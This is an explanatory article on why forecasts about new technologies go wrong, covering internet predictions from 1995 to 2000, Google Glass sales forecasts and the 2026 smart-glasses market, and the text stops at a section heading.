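# Why people misjudge which new technologies will transform life: the internet, Google Glass, cryptocurrency and what they teach about AI

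## What counts as misjudging a new technology?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what an invention will do, when it will arrive and how many people will use it. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it grew into a discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to know which inventions would matter to its armed forces. Most of the forecasts people remember come from outside the discipline, from executives, investors and journalists commenting on existing products. Some of them dismissed technologies that later changed daily life, while others announced revolutions that did not come. People now make both kinds of forecast about artificial intelligence.

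It is not always obvious who was wrong about a new technology. In June 2022 the New York Times columnist Shira Ovide reviewed a decade of technologies that were supposed to be revolutionary, in a column that Jordan News republished as *A short history of tech predictions*. Her examples included Google Glass, a computer headset shaped like spectacles that Google released in a test version in 2013, and Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walked around their neighbourhoods looking for animated creatures. Both use augmented reality (AR), which lays digital images over a view of the real world. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told investors in 2016 that AR "can be huge". Ovide's verdict was "It wasn't", but she added that it still might be.

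She offered two explanations and did not choose between them. Perhaps Glass and Pokémon Go were building blocks that helped engineers refine their ideas, and chips, cameras and software have improved since. Or perhaps technologists were about to be wrong again, for a reason that better hardware cannot fix: any new device has to do something that a phone can't, and nobody had yet said what that was. NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters, was more confident. It published "And it will be. Just wait and see" in response to Cook's claim that AR could be huge.

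That reply is a problem because nobody can refute it. Someone who calls Glass a failure and someone who calls it early may agree about everything that has happened so far and disagree only about whether it will succeed at some unspecified time in the future.

### Five claims in one

The prediction "This will be huge" combines at least five claims. Capability is what a technology can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is how many people or firms use it, and how often. A transformative effect is a large, measurable change that the technology causes in how people live or work. Market value is what investors will pay for the companies or assets involved. Timing is the date by which any of this happens. The National Research Council's definition of technology forecasting covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but not share prices or effects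 on daily life, which are the subject of most public arguments.

People often adopt new technologies that end up having little effect. Cook said in 2013 that gadgets for the wrist could be "a profound area of technology". Many people bought them, but Ovide still counted his forecast as a miss because they had not been as momentous as he hoped.

A single forecast can also be right on one claim and wrong on another. In April 2007, before the iPhone went on sale, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer said there was "no chance" of its winning significant market share, a line that often appears in lists of terrible predictions. His full remark, reproduced in *Dumb iPhone predictions* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008), was more careful. He allowed that Apple might make a lot of money, and guessed that it might get 2% or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold. By October 2008 Apple had shipped 10 million iPhones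 that year, under 1% of that total, so Ballmer had slightly overestimated early adoption. He was right about the money, since Apple already ranked third in the world by phone revenue. The Register's *Ballmer* (2007) had pointed out within days of his remark that the money was the whole point. His forecast proved wrong only over a longer period, as Apple's share went well past 3% and the smartphone became, in Ovide's phrase, the centre of our digital lives.

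Market value is even less closely tied to a technology's effect. In *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), the investor Warren Buffett said he believed wholeheartedly in the information revolution, then explained why that was no reason to buy shares in it. Cars transformed America, but at least 2,000 makes of car had dwindled to three US companies by the 1990s. Airlines did worse. Buffett estimated that, as of 1992, all US airlines together had made no money since the industry began. A company's profits depend on an advantage that competitors cannot copy, and an industry can change the world without giving any company such an advantage.

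Cisco makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. Its market value passed $500 billion in March 2000 and had fallen to about $60 billion by October 2002. *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the share price did not regain its 2000 high until December 2025. Someone who bought at the top because the internet would need a great many routers was right, but waited nearly 26 years to break even, not counting dividends and inflation.

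### Forecasts that can fail

A resolvable forecast is a prediction with a date, a measure and a threshold, so that anyone can later check whether it came true. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, uses what he calls the clairvoyance test. In *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, the test is to imagine handing your question to a genuine clairvoyant and ask whether that person could look into the future and definitively tell you the answer. "Will AR be huge?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what you meant by "huge". Shortform's summary of Tetlock's work notes that Ballmer's "significant" fails for the same reason. Ordinary verbs can fail too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives an example about the driverless-taxi company Waymo, "Will Waymo expand to London?" To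 "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which can happen months apart.

Cook's remark is hard to prove wrong because it says only what "can" happen and doesn't define "huge". A testable version might have read: "Companies will sell at least 50 million AR headsets or glasses worldwide during 2021, by the count of the research firm IDC, and I put the chance at 30%." This version has a date, a measure and a threshold, and the sales claim would have proved false. The probability matters too. According to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, researchers can only score forecasts that clearly state both the event and its probability, and most real-world forecasts state neither clearly.

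A defender of Cook could fairly object that this measure leaves out AR on phones. He was speaking just after the release of Pokémon Go, which runs on a phone, and phone apps that draw dog ears on a selfie are also AR. If everybody who uses such apps were counted, his forecast might have proved correct. The two sides should argue about the definition before the outcome is known, when neither can tell which definition will favor it.

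Questions precise enough for anyone to settle tend to be smaller than the vague ones people care about. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Metaculus, a forecasting website, rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as too ambiguous and suggests asking for the country's future score in an annual report on political freedom. That question can be answered, but it covers much less than people mean by collapse. Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear on the big one. For AR, these might cover headset sales, hours of use per week and the number of employers who train staff with it. When he presented the idea, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that separate small events may not add up to the large conclusion. Tetlock conceded this and claimed only that they shift the odds in a debate.

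The National Research Council goes further and counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, even if it turns out to be inaccurate. That seems right for a company or an army planning its research, since a warning can be useful even when the danger never arrives. But an outsider deciding whether to believe the same person's next forecast needs to check whether the earlier ones were accurate.

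### The four outcomes

Once a forecast is resolvable, it can end in four ways.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | Correct prediction: Bill Gates's pocket-sized "wallet PC" | Overprediction: atomic power "too cheap to meter" |
| **Not predicted, or dismissed** | Underprediction: electric light, which one professor expected to vanish after the Paris Exhibition | Correct dismissal: examples are hard to find, because nobody collects them |

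Overprediction means forecasting more, or sooner, than happens; underprediction means forecasting less, or later. The famous anecdotes come almost entirely from these two categories because people collect them by looking for failures. Victor Navasky's book *The Experts Speak* contains a couple of thousand expert blunders. While compiling it, he asked the public for help, and Ralph Nader passed on the request in *Navasky's Satire*, which asked readers for examples of failed expertise but not of experts who had been right. The iPhone list that includes Ballmer came from a website collecting the dumbest things people had said about the phone, so it excluded anyone who said in 2007 that it would sell well.

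This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people see only some of the cases. Correct dismissals don't make good stories, and correct predictions often seem obvious afterwards. Quartz looked back at forecasts from the mid-1990s and found some that hold up "with eerie precision", but people don't pass those around.

Judging forecasts fairly takes four counts: how often the event did and didn't happen after a "yes" forecast, and the same for a "no" forecast. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives all four for the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley began issuing for eighteen regions of the United States in 1884. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and one came 28 times. He forecast none 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. A list of only his 95 errors would make him look incompetent. His overall score of 96.6% correct makes him look brilliant, but forecasting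 "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Neither impression is fair, because his warnings carried real information. Tornadoes followed 28% of them, compared with under 2% of all his forecasts. For technology, the count of correct "no" forecasts is usually missing, since nobody keeps a register of the inventions that everyone ignored and that went nowhere.

People sometimes become famous for correctly predicting a big success, and this can also mislead. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a survey of economic forecasters to argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to what they have just seen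 predict them often and are occasionally right.

### S-curves, reference classes and base rates

Adoption usually follows an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of a new kind of seed across American states, using the logistic function

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where P is the share of users at time t, K the final level, b the speed and a the term that fixes the starting date. Griliches (1960) found the same shape in farm machinery and in doctors' use of new drugs. The speeds vary enormously. To go from about 10% to 90% of US households took the car 74 years, the telephone 66 and colour television 19, by the figures in Tech Brew's *Tech Adoption Rates Keep Getting Steeper* (2019). The telephone had the handicap of needing wires to every house, as Transport Geography's *US Household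 Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* points out.

The formula also shows why early sales are a poor guide to how widely a technology will eventually spread. While P is small, it grows almost exactly exponentially, as K·e^a·e^(bt). Forecasters can estimate b from early data, but they can't separate K from a, so a gadget that will end up in 5% of households may look identical for years to one that will end up in 95%.

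When the trend so far is inconclusive, a forecaster can look at what happened in similar cases. The group of past cases used for comparison is the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred within it. For somebody choosing a car company to invest in around 1905, Buffett's list is a reference class, and three survivors from 2,000 makes is a base rate of roughly one in 700 (which overstates the failures, since some makes disappeared through mergers). The same list is useless for predicting whether cars would change daily life, and railways and bicycles would be a better comparison. Even for a given question, the choice of class is open to argument. Glass belongs among wearable computers, but also among clumsy first versions of products that later sold. One partial safeguard, which the National Research Council takes from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and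 Scott Armstrong, is to have experts list as many analogies as they can before anyone rates how close each one is. Another is to remember how often nothing changes, since the status quo held about 70% of the time in the last year of Tetlock's tournament.

The internet, Google Glass and cryptocurrency are useful for testing these distinctions because they turned out so differently. The internet succeeded after a crash that had seemed to prove its doubters right. Glass failed as a product, but the idea later returned in another form. Cryptocurrency, digital money that runs on a shared ledger without a central bank, has made some people very rich, but its supporters and critics still dispute what it is for. These three cases can't show how often people misjudge new technologies, because they are famous for the same reasons that other examples end up in books of blunders. But the record of who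 predicted what and when is unusually full, which makes it possible to check each forecast claim by claim.

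## What did people predict about the internet, and how did it turn out?

The internet is a network of computer networks that exchange data under common rules. Researchers had used it for two decades before most people heard of it. The World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, gave other people a reason to join. By 1995, private companies were taking over the main long-distance lines (the backbone) from the US government. The best-known forecasts date from the next few years. People went online quickly, but for a long time they bought little there.

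| Year | People online worldwide | US adults online | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | under 40 million | 14% | close to zero |
| 2000 | 304 million | about 50% | about 1% |
| 2005 | about 1 billion | 68% | about 2.5% |
| 2010 | about 2 billion | 76% | about 4.5% |
| 2015 | about 3 billion | 86% | about 7% |
| 2025 | 6.1 billion | about 95% | about 16% |

The figures for US adults come from Pew Research Center surveys, and most of the retail shares come from the Census Bureau. The world total for 2000 is an estimate in *Digital Economy 2000* (2000), a US Commerce Department report. The latest count, by the United Nations agency ITU (2026), is 6.3 billion people online, or 76% of the world's population.

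### Three sceptics

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had been online for twenty years and had once caught a hacker. On 27 February 1995, Newsweek ran his essay under the headline "The Internet? Bah!" (Poynter, 2015). In its most quoted line, he responded "Uh, sure" to the idea that we would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Amazon opened that July and two years later was selling $148 million worth of books a year.

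The full essay, which The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints, is better than that line. Stoll spent fifteen minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and didn't find it. He got hundreds of files, including a biography by an eighth grader, a computer game that didn't work and a picture of a London monument. A candidate for county executive in a rich suburb of New York had put every press release online, and fewer than 30 voters had looked. Stoll also wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money online and that nobody could take a laptop to the beach.

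These were fair descriptions of the internet in early 1995, but Stoll mistakenly treated the conditions they described as permanent. His book *Silicon Snake Oil* came out the same year. WJC (2018) notes in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that the book contained little about the Web, just as graphical browsers and better search engines were making the Web popular.

Some of his other complaints still apply. He wrote that the internet had no editors or reviewers, so "You don't know what to ignore and what's worth reading." He also complained of harassment and anonymous threats. He mocked the promise that shops would become obsolete, and shops still take about five-sixths of American retail spending. He did not predict that the internet would fail, although The Hustle ran a headline saying he did. He later called the essay a "howler" and explained that he had been arguing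 against widespread commentary that the internet would solve our problems.

In December 1995, Robert Metcalfe predicted in the trade paper InfoWorld that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He had invented Ethernet, the standard way of wiring office computers together, and founded the network company 3Com. Elon University keeps his column in a database of early predictions about the internet.

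He had several reasons. Elon University quotes him as saying that the reaction to a single jury verdict, in the O.J. Simpson trial, had choked the network. Customers paid a flat monthly rate, so heavier use brought in no extra money to pay for new lines. He also wrote that investors had put a great deal of money into the internet during 1995 and got very little back, and Elon University records that he expected everyone to notice this in January. Finally, he thought the network would fail to carry video and would stop growing without it.

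The internet collapse that Metcalfe predicted didn't happen. In front of about 1,000 people at a Web conference in April 1997, he tried to eat a cake iced to look like his column instead of the column itself. The crowd booed, so he blended the column with some liquid and ate the pulp with a spoon, according to Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* (1997).

Metcalfe's written retraction was only partial. In *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997), he said he had been wrong because the internet had not suffered a "gigalapse", which he defined as a billion user-hours lost in a single outage. The worst outage of 1996, at America Online, lost 118 million user-hours, about an eighth of that. He added that he stood by his story. The network consultant Kent England replied on the same mailing list, NANOG, that the original column had said only "collapse", without defining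 it that way. So Metcalfe had chosen the threshold after the event, although his prediction was still wrong by that threshold.

England then went through the column's ten predictions and judged four correct. One of the four is puzzling, since England credits Metcalfe with a forecast about advertisers right after saying that it didn't seem to be true. He thought Metcalfe was largely right about disappointed investors, slow online payment and phone companies that had not yet met the demand for the internet, but wrong about nearly every catastrophe. Metcalfe had identified real weaknesses but underestimated how well a growing network could function despite them. He thought flat rates would leave it short of money, but they turned out to help. *The Emerging Digital Economy II*, a 1999 Commerce Department report by Henry, Cooke and colleagues, gave flat-rate pricing as one reason Americans shopped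 online more than people in countries with per-minute charges.

The economist Paul Krugman made the third famous forecast in the technology magazine Red Herring in June 1998. He wrote that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". This forecast is harder to excuse as an early guess, since 100 million people were already online. But *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998), the article in which it appeared, contains a serious argument.

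Krugman had gone back to *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived. Undersea cities and house-cleaning robots, for example, had not. He could not think of one important technology since 1967 that Kahn had missed, so all the errors he found were overpredictions. Krugman thought technology had fallen short of Kahn's predictions because computing power had grown enormously without a matching gain in usefulness (word processors, in his view, had hardly improved since the late 1980s) and because the progress was confined to an industry that employed at most 3% or 4% of workers.

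Working out a base rate like this was a sensible way to start, but Kahn's successes were mainly in information processing, as Krugman himself pointed out. They included home computers that search databases and send messages. A forecaster who used only Kahn's record on information technology as the reference class would have been much more optimistic about the internet.

Krugman expected the internet's growth to slow because he believed, wrongly, that "most people have nothing to say to each other". He thought this would expose a flaw in Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about how a network's value grows with its membership.

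His first explanation of the line was also wrong. In 2013 he told Business Insider (*Paul Krugman Responds To All The People Throwing Around His Old Internet Quote*) that it came from a playful piece for the New York Times Magazine's centenary, written as if from the year 2098. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found that the piece dated from 1996 and did not contain the line. Krugman then said that he must have written the Red Herring article quickly, was trying to be provocative, and "got it wrong".

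### The enthusiasts

On its July 1997 cover, the technology magazine Wired promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and "a better environment for the whole world". The futurist Peter Schwartz and the magazine's features editor, Peter Leyden, made the case in an essay called "The Long Boom". In *The end of the Long Boom*, Dunn (2022) calls the essay's central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy" in which open markets, free trade and new technology would bring peace and affluence to billions.

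Schwartz and Leyden reasoned that the end of the Cold War had opened most of the world to trade, that computing and biotechnology would raise output, and that bigger networks would be better for everyone in them. Some of their predictions came true. They expected tax revenue to grow enough by about 2000 to solve the US government's deficit problem, and the government did run surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Other predictions were wrong, including that Russia would have a solid market economy from about 2005 and that humans would land on Mars by 2020.

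They also printed a list of ten "scenario spoilers" that could cut the boom short, including a Russian kleptocracy and an uncontrollable plague. The political scientist David Karpf quotes Leyden's later assessment in *The Curse of the Long Boom*. Leyden concedes that all ten happened in some form, but holds that the main story "pretty much played out" anyway, citing 4 billion internet users, a trillion-dollar Apple and China's escape from mass poverty. Karpf objects that people can never learn from a forecast if they rewrite it to have been right all along. That seems fair, since it is hard to see what would have counted as failure if the boom counts as a success with or without the spoilers.

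Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping out the next 20 year boom* quotes a claim that is easier to check, from the book that followed in 1999, that economies could sustain growth of between 4% and 6% a year. At 4%, the US economy would have more than doubled in the next twenty years, but it grew by about half.

The most damaging forecast of the period was presented as a measurement. In April 1998, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it by more than twelve in a year. The report was written for the US Commerce Department, so AP reported the figure as something "the government said".

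Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, spent years correcting the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, but before and after that it roughly doubled each year. His table in *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* shows that US backbones carried about 16 terabytes in December 1994, 1,500 in December 1996 and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000.

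Anyone could have caught the error with a short calculation, which Odlyzko's *Internet growth* sets out. If traffic doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold each year, or nearly 17 million-fold over the six years from the end of 1994. It would then have reached about 240 million terabytes a month. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, each would have had to account for 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

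In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) reports that the Commerce Department took the number from a paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) had already noticed, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, just when the spurt did. Odlyzko (2010) adds that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on all networks.

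Some evidence at the time contradicted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In November 1997 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, wrote in an email preserved by Columbia University that traffic on the backbone of his company, MCI, was growing 100% a year, though others reported higher rates. In 2010 Odlyzko asked experienced engineers at large networks about the claim and found that they had known it was false by the late 1990s but hadn't said so in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the claim useful when they asked their bosses for money. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko persuaded managers at AT&T's internet service that internet traffic was really doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so the company was gaining on its rivals, and he was surprised that many of the managers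 looked disappointed.

### Shops and shares

The forecasts for online shopping were much better than the ones for traffic. Margherio and colleagues collected estimates that ranged from a cautious $7 billion by 2000 to $115 billion in five to eight years. The cautious estimate was far too low, as Henry and colleagues estimated that sales had probably passed it in 1998. Forecasters then raised their forecasts to $40 billion to $80 billion by 2002. The Census Bureau later counted about $45 billion for 2002 and roughly $115 billion for 2006, within the eight years allowed by the highest early estimate. Margherio and colleagues also cited experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, and they were right to within about a year.

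These successes did not help people who bought the shares. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 78%, from 5,049 at the close on 10 March 2000 to 1,114 on 9 October 2002, and did not close above its peak until April 2015. The traffic myth contributed to this. In 2000 the head of Level 3, which was laying fibre-optic cable, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the country could not possibly build enough fibre. Odlyzko observes that if demand is growing sixteenfold a year, no price seems too high for the company that gets there first. Demand only doubled each year, and many of the cable companies went bankrupt, leaving unused fibre in the ground.

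Metcalfe's warning about investors looks better in this light, though it came four years early. The Nasdaq was a little above 1,000 when he published it, so an investor who sold that day missed the boom but ended up hardly worse off than one who held on until the autumn of 2002.

Picking the right companies was harder than predicting the trend. Margherio and colleagues described Amazon and Garden Escape, a gardening shop with a virtual inventory, as examples of the same promising business. Garden Escape renamed itself Garden.com, sold shares to the public in 1999 and announced in November 2000 that it was closing. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90%, but it went on to become one of the largest companies in the world. Netscape, whose browser had done most to popularise the Web, lost its market to Microsoft. Webvan, which delivered groceries ordered online, went bankrupt in 2001 because it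 built its warehouses before there were enough customers. Its founders were right about what people would eventually want, and supermarkets now routinely deliver online orders.

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, had a mixed record. In a memo to staff in May 1995, he called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC of 1981. He warned them about Netscape and the possibility that someone would build a device much cheaper than a PC that was good enough for browsing the Web. Yet his book *The Road Ahead*, published that November, treated the existing internet as a forerunner of a future "information highway". He gave the internet far more space when he revised the book a year later. The book also described a pocket-sized "wallet PC" that closely resembled a smartphone. Microsoft spent many years trying to sell smartphones, but Apple and Google took the market.

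### Did the internet change the economy?

Krugman's fax remark is partly about productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, and on that subject his record is not quite as bad as it looks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US productivity outside farming grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, nearly 3% from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.5% again from 2004 to 2019. In 1998, in the middle of the years of faster growth, he had predicted a sharp drop. He later admitted his mistake. Econlib (2014) quotes him as saying he had been sceptical about a productivity boom "and I was wrong, OK?"

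But the boom ended just as broadband, and then smartphones, were spreading. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* therefore judges his forecast completely wrong about how much people would use the internet, but more defensible about its economic impact. His claim that progress was confined to one part of the economy also has some support. Henry and colleagues found that from 1990 to 1997, output per worker grew 10.4% a year in the industries that made computers, software and communications equipment, and 0.5% a year everywhere else.

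This defence has two problems. First, Krugman's prediction was for 2005, and the decade before that was the economy's best for productivity growth in a generation. Much of that growth came from information technology, though economists can't cleanly separate the internet's share from that of cheaper computers. Second, productivity statistics measure what people pay for, and much of what they do online is free. A search that finds the date of Trafalgar in two seconds saves Stoll a quarter of an hour but adds almost nothing to national output. The internet has clearly transformed how people communicate, look things up and spend their free time, but its effect on long-run economic growth is much less certain.

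### The score, claim by claim

| Kind of claim | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Metcalfe: the network collapses in 1996 | Wrong |
| Capability | Metcalfe: it fails to carry video | Right for 1996, wrong later |
| Adoption | Stoll: people won't soon buy books online | Wrong within two years |
| Adoption | Krugman: the internet's growth slows drastically | Wrong |
| Adoption | Commerce Department: $7 billion of online retail by 2000 | Underprediction |
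| Adoption | Commerce Department: a billion users by 2005 | Right |
| Adoption | UUNET and others: traffic doubles every 100 days | True in 1995–96, then a large overprediction |
| Effect | Stoll: unreliable information is a lasting problem | Right |
| Effect | Krugman: "information economy" sounds silly by 2008 | Wrong |
| Effect | Schwartz and Leyden: growth of 4% to 6% a year | Overprediction |
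| Market value | Metcalfe: investors notice the losses in January 1996 | Right in substance, four years early |
| Market value | Buyers of March 2000: technology shares are worth the price | Wrong for 15 years |

The sceptics were most wrong about adoption, and the enthusiasts about economic growth and share prices. Krugman got one of his less famous forecasts right. He predicted that within twenty years there would be a shortage of raw materials like that of the 1970s, and Econlib (2010), which is otherwise scathing about his article, acknowledges that their prices did rise.

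### What could an informed person have known in 1995?

The internet's growth was public knowledge. The number of connected computers had grown from 1.8 million in July 1993 to 3.2 million a year later and 6.6 million in July 1995. Traffic had doubled every year since 1990. Stoll's 30 voters were a real observation, but they came from one county at the very start of the internet's S-shaped growth curve.

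Data on the cost of computing was also public. Intel's figures, which Margherio and colleagues reproduce, show the price of a fixed amount of processing power falling from $230 in 1991 to $16 in 1995. A forecaster considering whether people would take a laptop to the beach could therefore expect computers to become cheaper and smaller, even without knowing what they would look like.

The missing complements were harder to judge. Shopping online needed a safe way to pay, a way to find things, a computer at home and a fast enough connection. In 1995 Netscape was already building encryption for card payments into its browser, and several groups were working on search engines. Trust grew with experience. Almost 75% of customers at the online florist 1-800-FLOWERS worried about card security in 1996, but fewer than a third did two years later. In 1998 just under 60% of American households still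 had no PC. Connections were also slower to improve, and people online most often used a modem that took 46 minutes to download a three-and-a-half-minute video. Metcalfe was right that the phone companies were a bottleneck, and his warning mattered for anyone planning to sell films over the internet in the 1990s.

Someone who sorted Stoll's complaints this way could have seen that well-funded companies were trying to solve the problems of payment, search and portability, and that falling costs were helping them. No similar trend was going to provide editors for the internet or make a chat line as good as coffee with a friend.

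Falling costs and rich backers did not reliably predict success. Interactive television also had both in 1995. Time Warner had just launched an expensive trial in Orlando, Florida, with films on demand and shopping by remote control, and it closed the service in 1997. Extrapolating from past growth was unreliable too. At the end of 1994, a projection that internet traffic would keep doubling every year would have given about 1,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000. The true figure was at least twenty times higher, because traffic grew exceptionally fast in two of those years, which could not be seen in the earlier trend. Projections that traffic would double every three months were much further off, too high by a factor of at least 6,000.

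The evidence available in 1995 was almost useless for predicting which companies would profit from the internet. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and Apple was months from bankruptcy in 1997.

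## Was Google Glass a bad idea or an early one?

Google announced Glass in April 2012. That June, four skydivers wearing it jumped from an airship and landed on the roof of a San Francisco conference centre, while the audience inside watched live video from the skydivers' glasses. Glass was a thin frame with a computer in one arm, a camera, and a small prism above the right eye that showed an image about as large as a 25-inch screen seen from eight feet away. A wearer could say "O.K., Glass" and ask for directions, a photo or a web search.

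Developers at the conference could order a test version, the Explorer Edition, for $1,500. Google began shipping it in April 2013, sold it to the American public at the same price from April 2014, and ended consumer sales in January 2015. Google released a workplace version in 2017, after trials in Boeing and GE factories, and another in 2019, which it stopped selling in March 2023.

### The sales forecasts

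| Forecaster | Published | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHS, optimistic case | April 2013 | 9.4 million smart glasses over 2012–16 | Developers write compelling apps |
| IHS, pessimistic case | April 2013 | About 1 million over 2012–16 | People use the glasses mainly as cameras |
| Juniper Research | November 2013 | 10 million a year by 2018 | Falling prices, attractive hardware and apps |
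| BI Intelligence | 2013 | 21 million a year by the end of 2018, at $500 each | Fast price cuts, a hit app, public acceptance |

The research firm IHS forecast sales of 1 million to 9.4 million for Google Glass and competing products. 9to5Google's *Google Glass and competitor products could hit 9.4m sales by 2016* joked that such a wide forecast could hardly go wrong, which is a little unfair because IHS explained what would produce each outcome. IHS said in its press release, which PhoneArena's *IHS* reproduces, that success depended on apps that told wearers something useful about what they were looking at, such as reviews of a restaurant. It gave no probabilities but thought the optimistic case more likely.

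BI Intelligence, which was selling a report on Glass at the time, was bolder. According to Business Insider's *BI INTELLIGENCE FORECAST*, price mattered most in its model, and it expected Google to cut the price from $1,500 to around $600 within two years. It also thought consumers would "probably get past the look of the device". Google ended consumer sales almost four years before the forecast's deadline without having cut the price, so BI Intelligence's most important condition was never met.

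BGR's *Smart glasses shipments seen hitting 10 million by 2018* (2013) reports that Juniper's forecast started from an estimate of 87,000 smart glasses shipped in 2013. IHS's optimistic scenario had called for 124,000 that year.

Google never said how many Glass units it sold, so nobody can check these forecasts exactly, but later sales show that the high ones were far off. IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) puts 2024 shipments of smart glasses without displays at 2.7 million. Even six years after the forecasts' deadline, that was only about a quarter of Juniper's number and an eighth of BI Intelligence's. IHS had defined smart glasses as wearable computers with a head-mounted display, so its definition would exclude these glasses.

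The best forecast came from ABI Research, a week after Google announced the end of consumer sales. In *Smart Glasses Set for Significant Enterprise, Not Consumer, Adoption in 2015*, the analyst Nick Spencer called the case for general-purpose consumer glasses weak. He said that projectors and batteries were not good enough, that most people who don't need glasses won't wear them, and that the device was obtrusive for the wearer and everybody nearby. ABI expected companies and public bodies to buy over 90% of the smart glasses sold in 2015. For consumers it preferred subtler devices such as smart watches or wireless earbuds, and both became very popular. But Spencer had the advantage of writing after Glass had failed, while the other three forecasters wrote before most people could buy it.

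### Smart glasses in late 2026

The glasses that eventually sold came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Ray-Ban Meta, which went on sale in October 2023, looks like an ordinary pair of Ray-Bans and contains a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant that answers aloud, but no display. The industry calls such products AI glasses. Omdia (2026), a research firm, counted 4.2 million shipped in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80% of market* (2026) adds that the market remains small. By comparison, phone makers ship more than a billion phones a year.

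Counterpoint, a rival firm, reported year-on-year growth of 263% for the same six months (Tang, 2026, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*). It found that 96% of the glasses had no display. Meta made 94% of the glasses without a display, according to *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026).

Other published growth rates for 2026 range from a steep rise to a steep fall, largely because the firms count different things. IDC's "smart eyewear" category includes virtual reality headsets, which are selling badly, so it grew by only 35% in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). A separate Omdia release (2026) combines headsets with display glasses and reports a 39% fall over the half-year. Even Counterpoint found growth of just 83% in the first quarter for a broader category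 it calls intelligent eyewear, according to *Global intelligent eyewear market surges as AR and smart glasses gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026).

The choice of quarter matters too. Shipments of glasses without displays rose from 2.25 million in the first quarter to 2.49 million in the second, but IDC's figures show year-on-year growth falling from 167% to 54%. Growth slowed because shipments in the second quarter of 2025 had been almost twice those in the first.

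Differences in the categories and quarters counted don't fully explain why the trackers disagree. Omdia's *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) gives a total for 2025 that implies companies shipped about 6.9 million in the second half of that year. Shipments would then have fallen by almost 40%, to 4.2 million, in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint reports that shipments of display-less glasses, nearly the whole market, rose by 22% over the same period. A Christmas peak can't account for this difference, since it would affect both counts. Omdia also calls its 4.2 million a record, which makes sense only if it meant a record for a first half or had since lowered its figure for 2025. The trackers do agree that people bought many more of these glasses than a year earlier, and that most had no display.

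Google is also returning to the market with glasses that have no display. On 12 November 2026, Google and Samsung opened pre-orders for glasses that run Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses. Mehta (2026), in *You can finally pre-order Samsung’s smart glasses with Android XR*, reports that they start at $395 and will be released on 10 December, with frames by the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. The glasses work mainly through sound. Models with displays "will have to wait", writes Schenck (2026) in *Samsung Android XR smart glasses pre-orders get started on November 12*. Rutherford (2026), who reviewed the glasses in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, came round to the idea after trying them.

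### Why did Glass fail?

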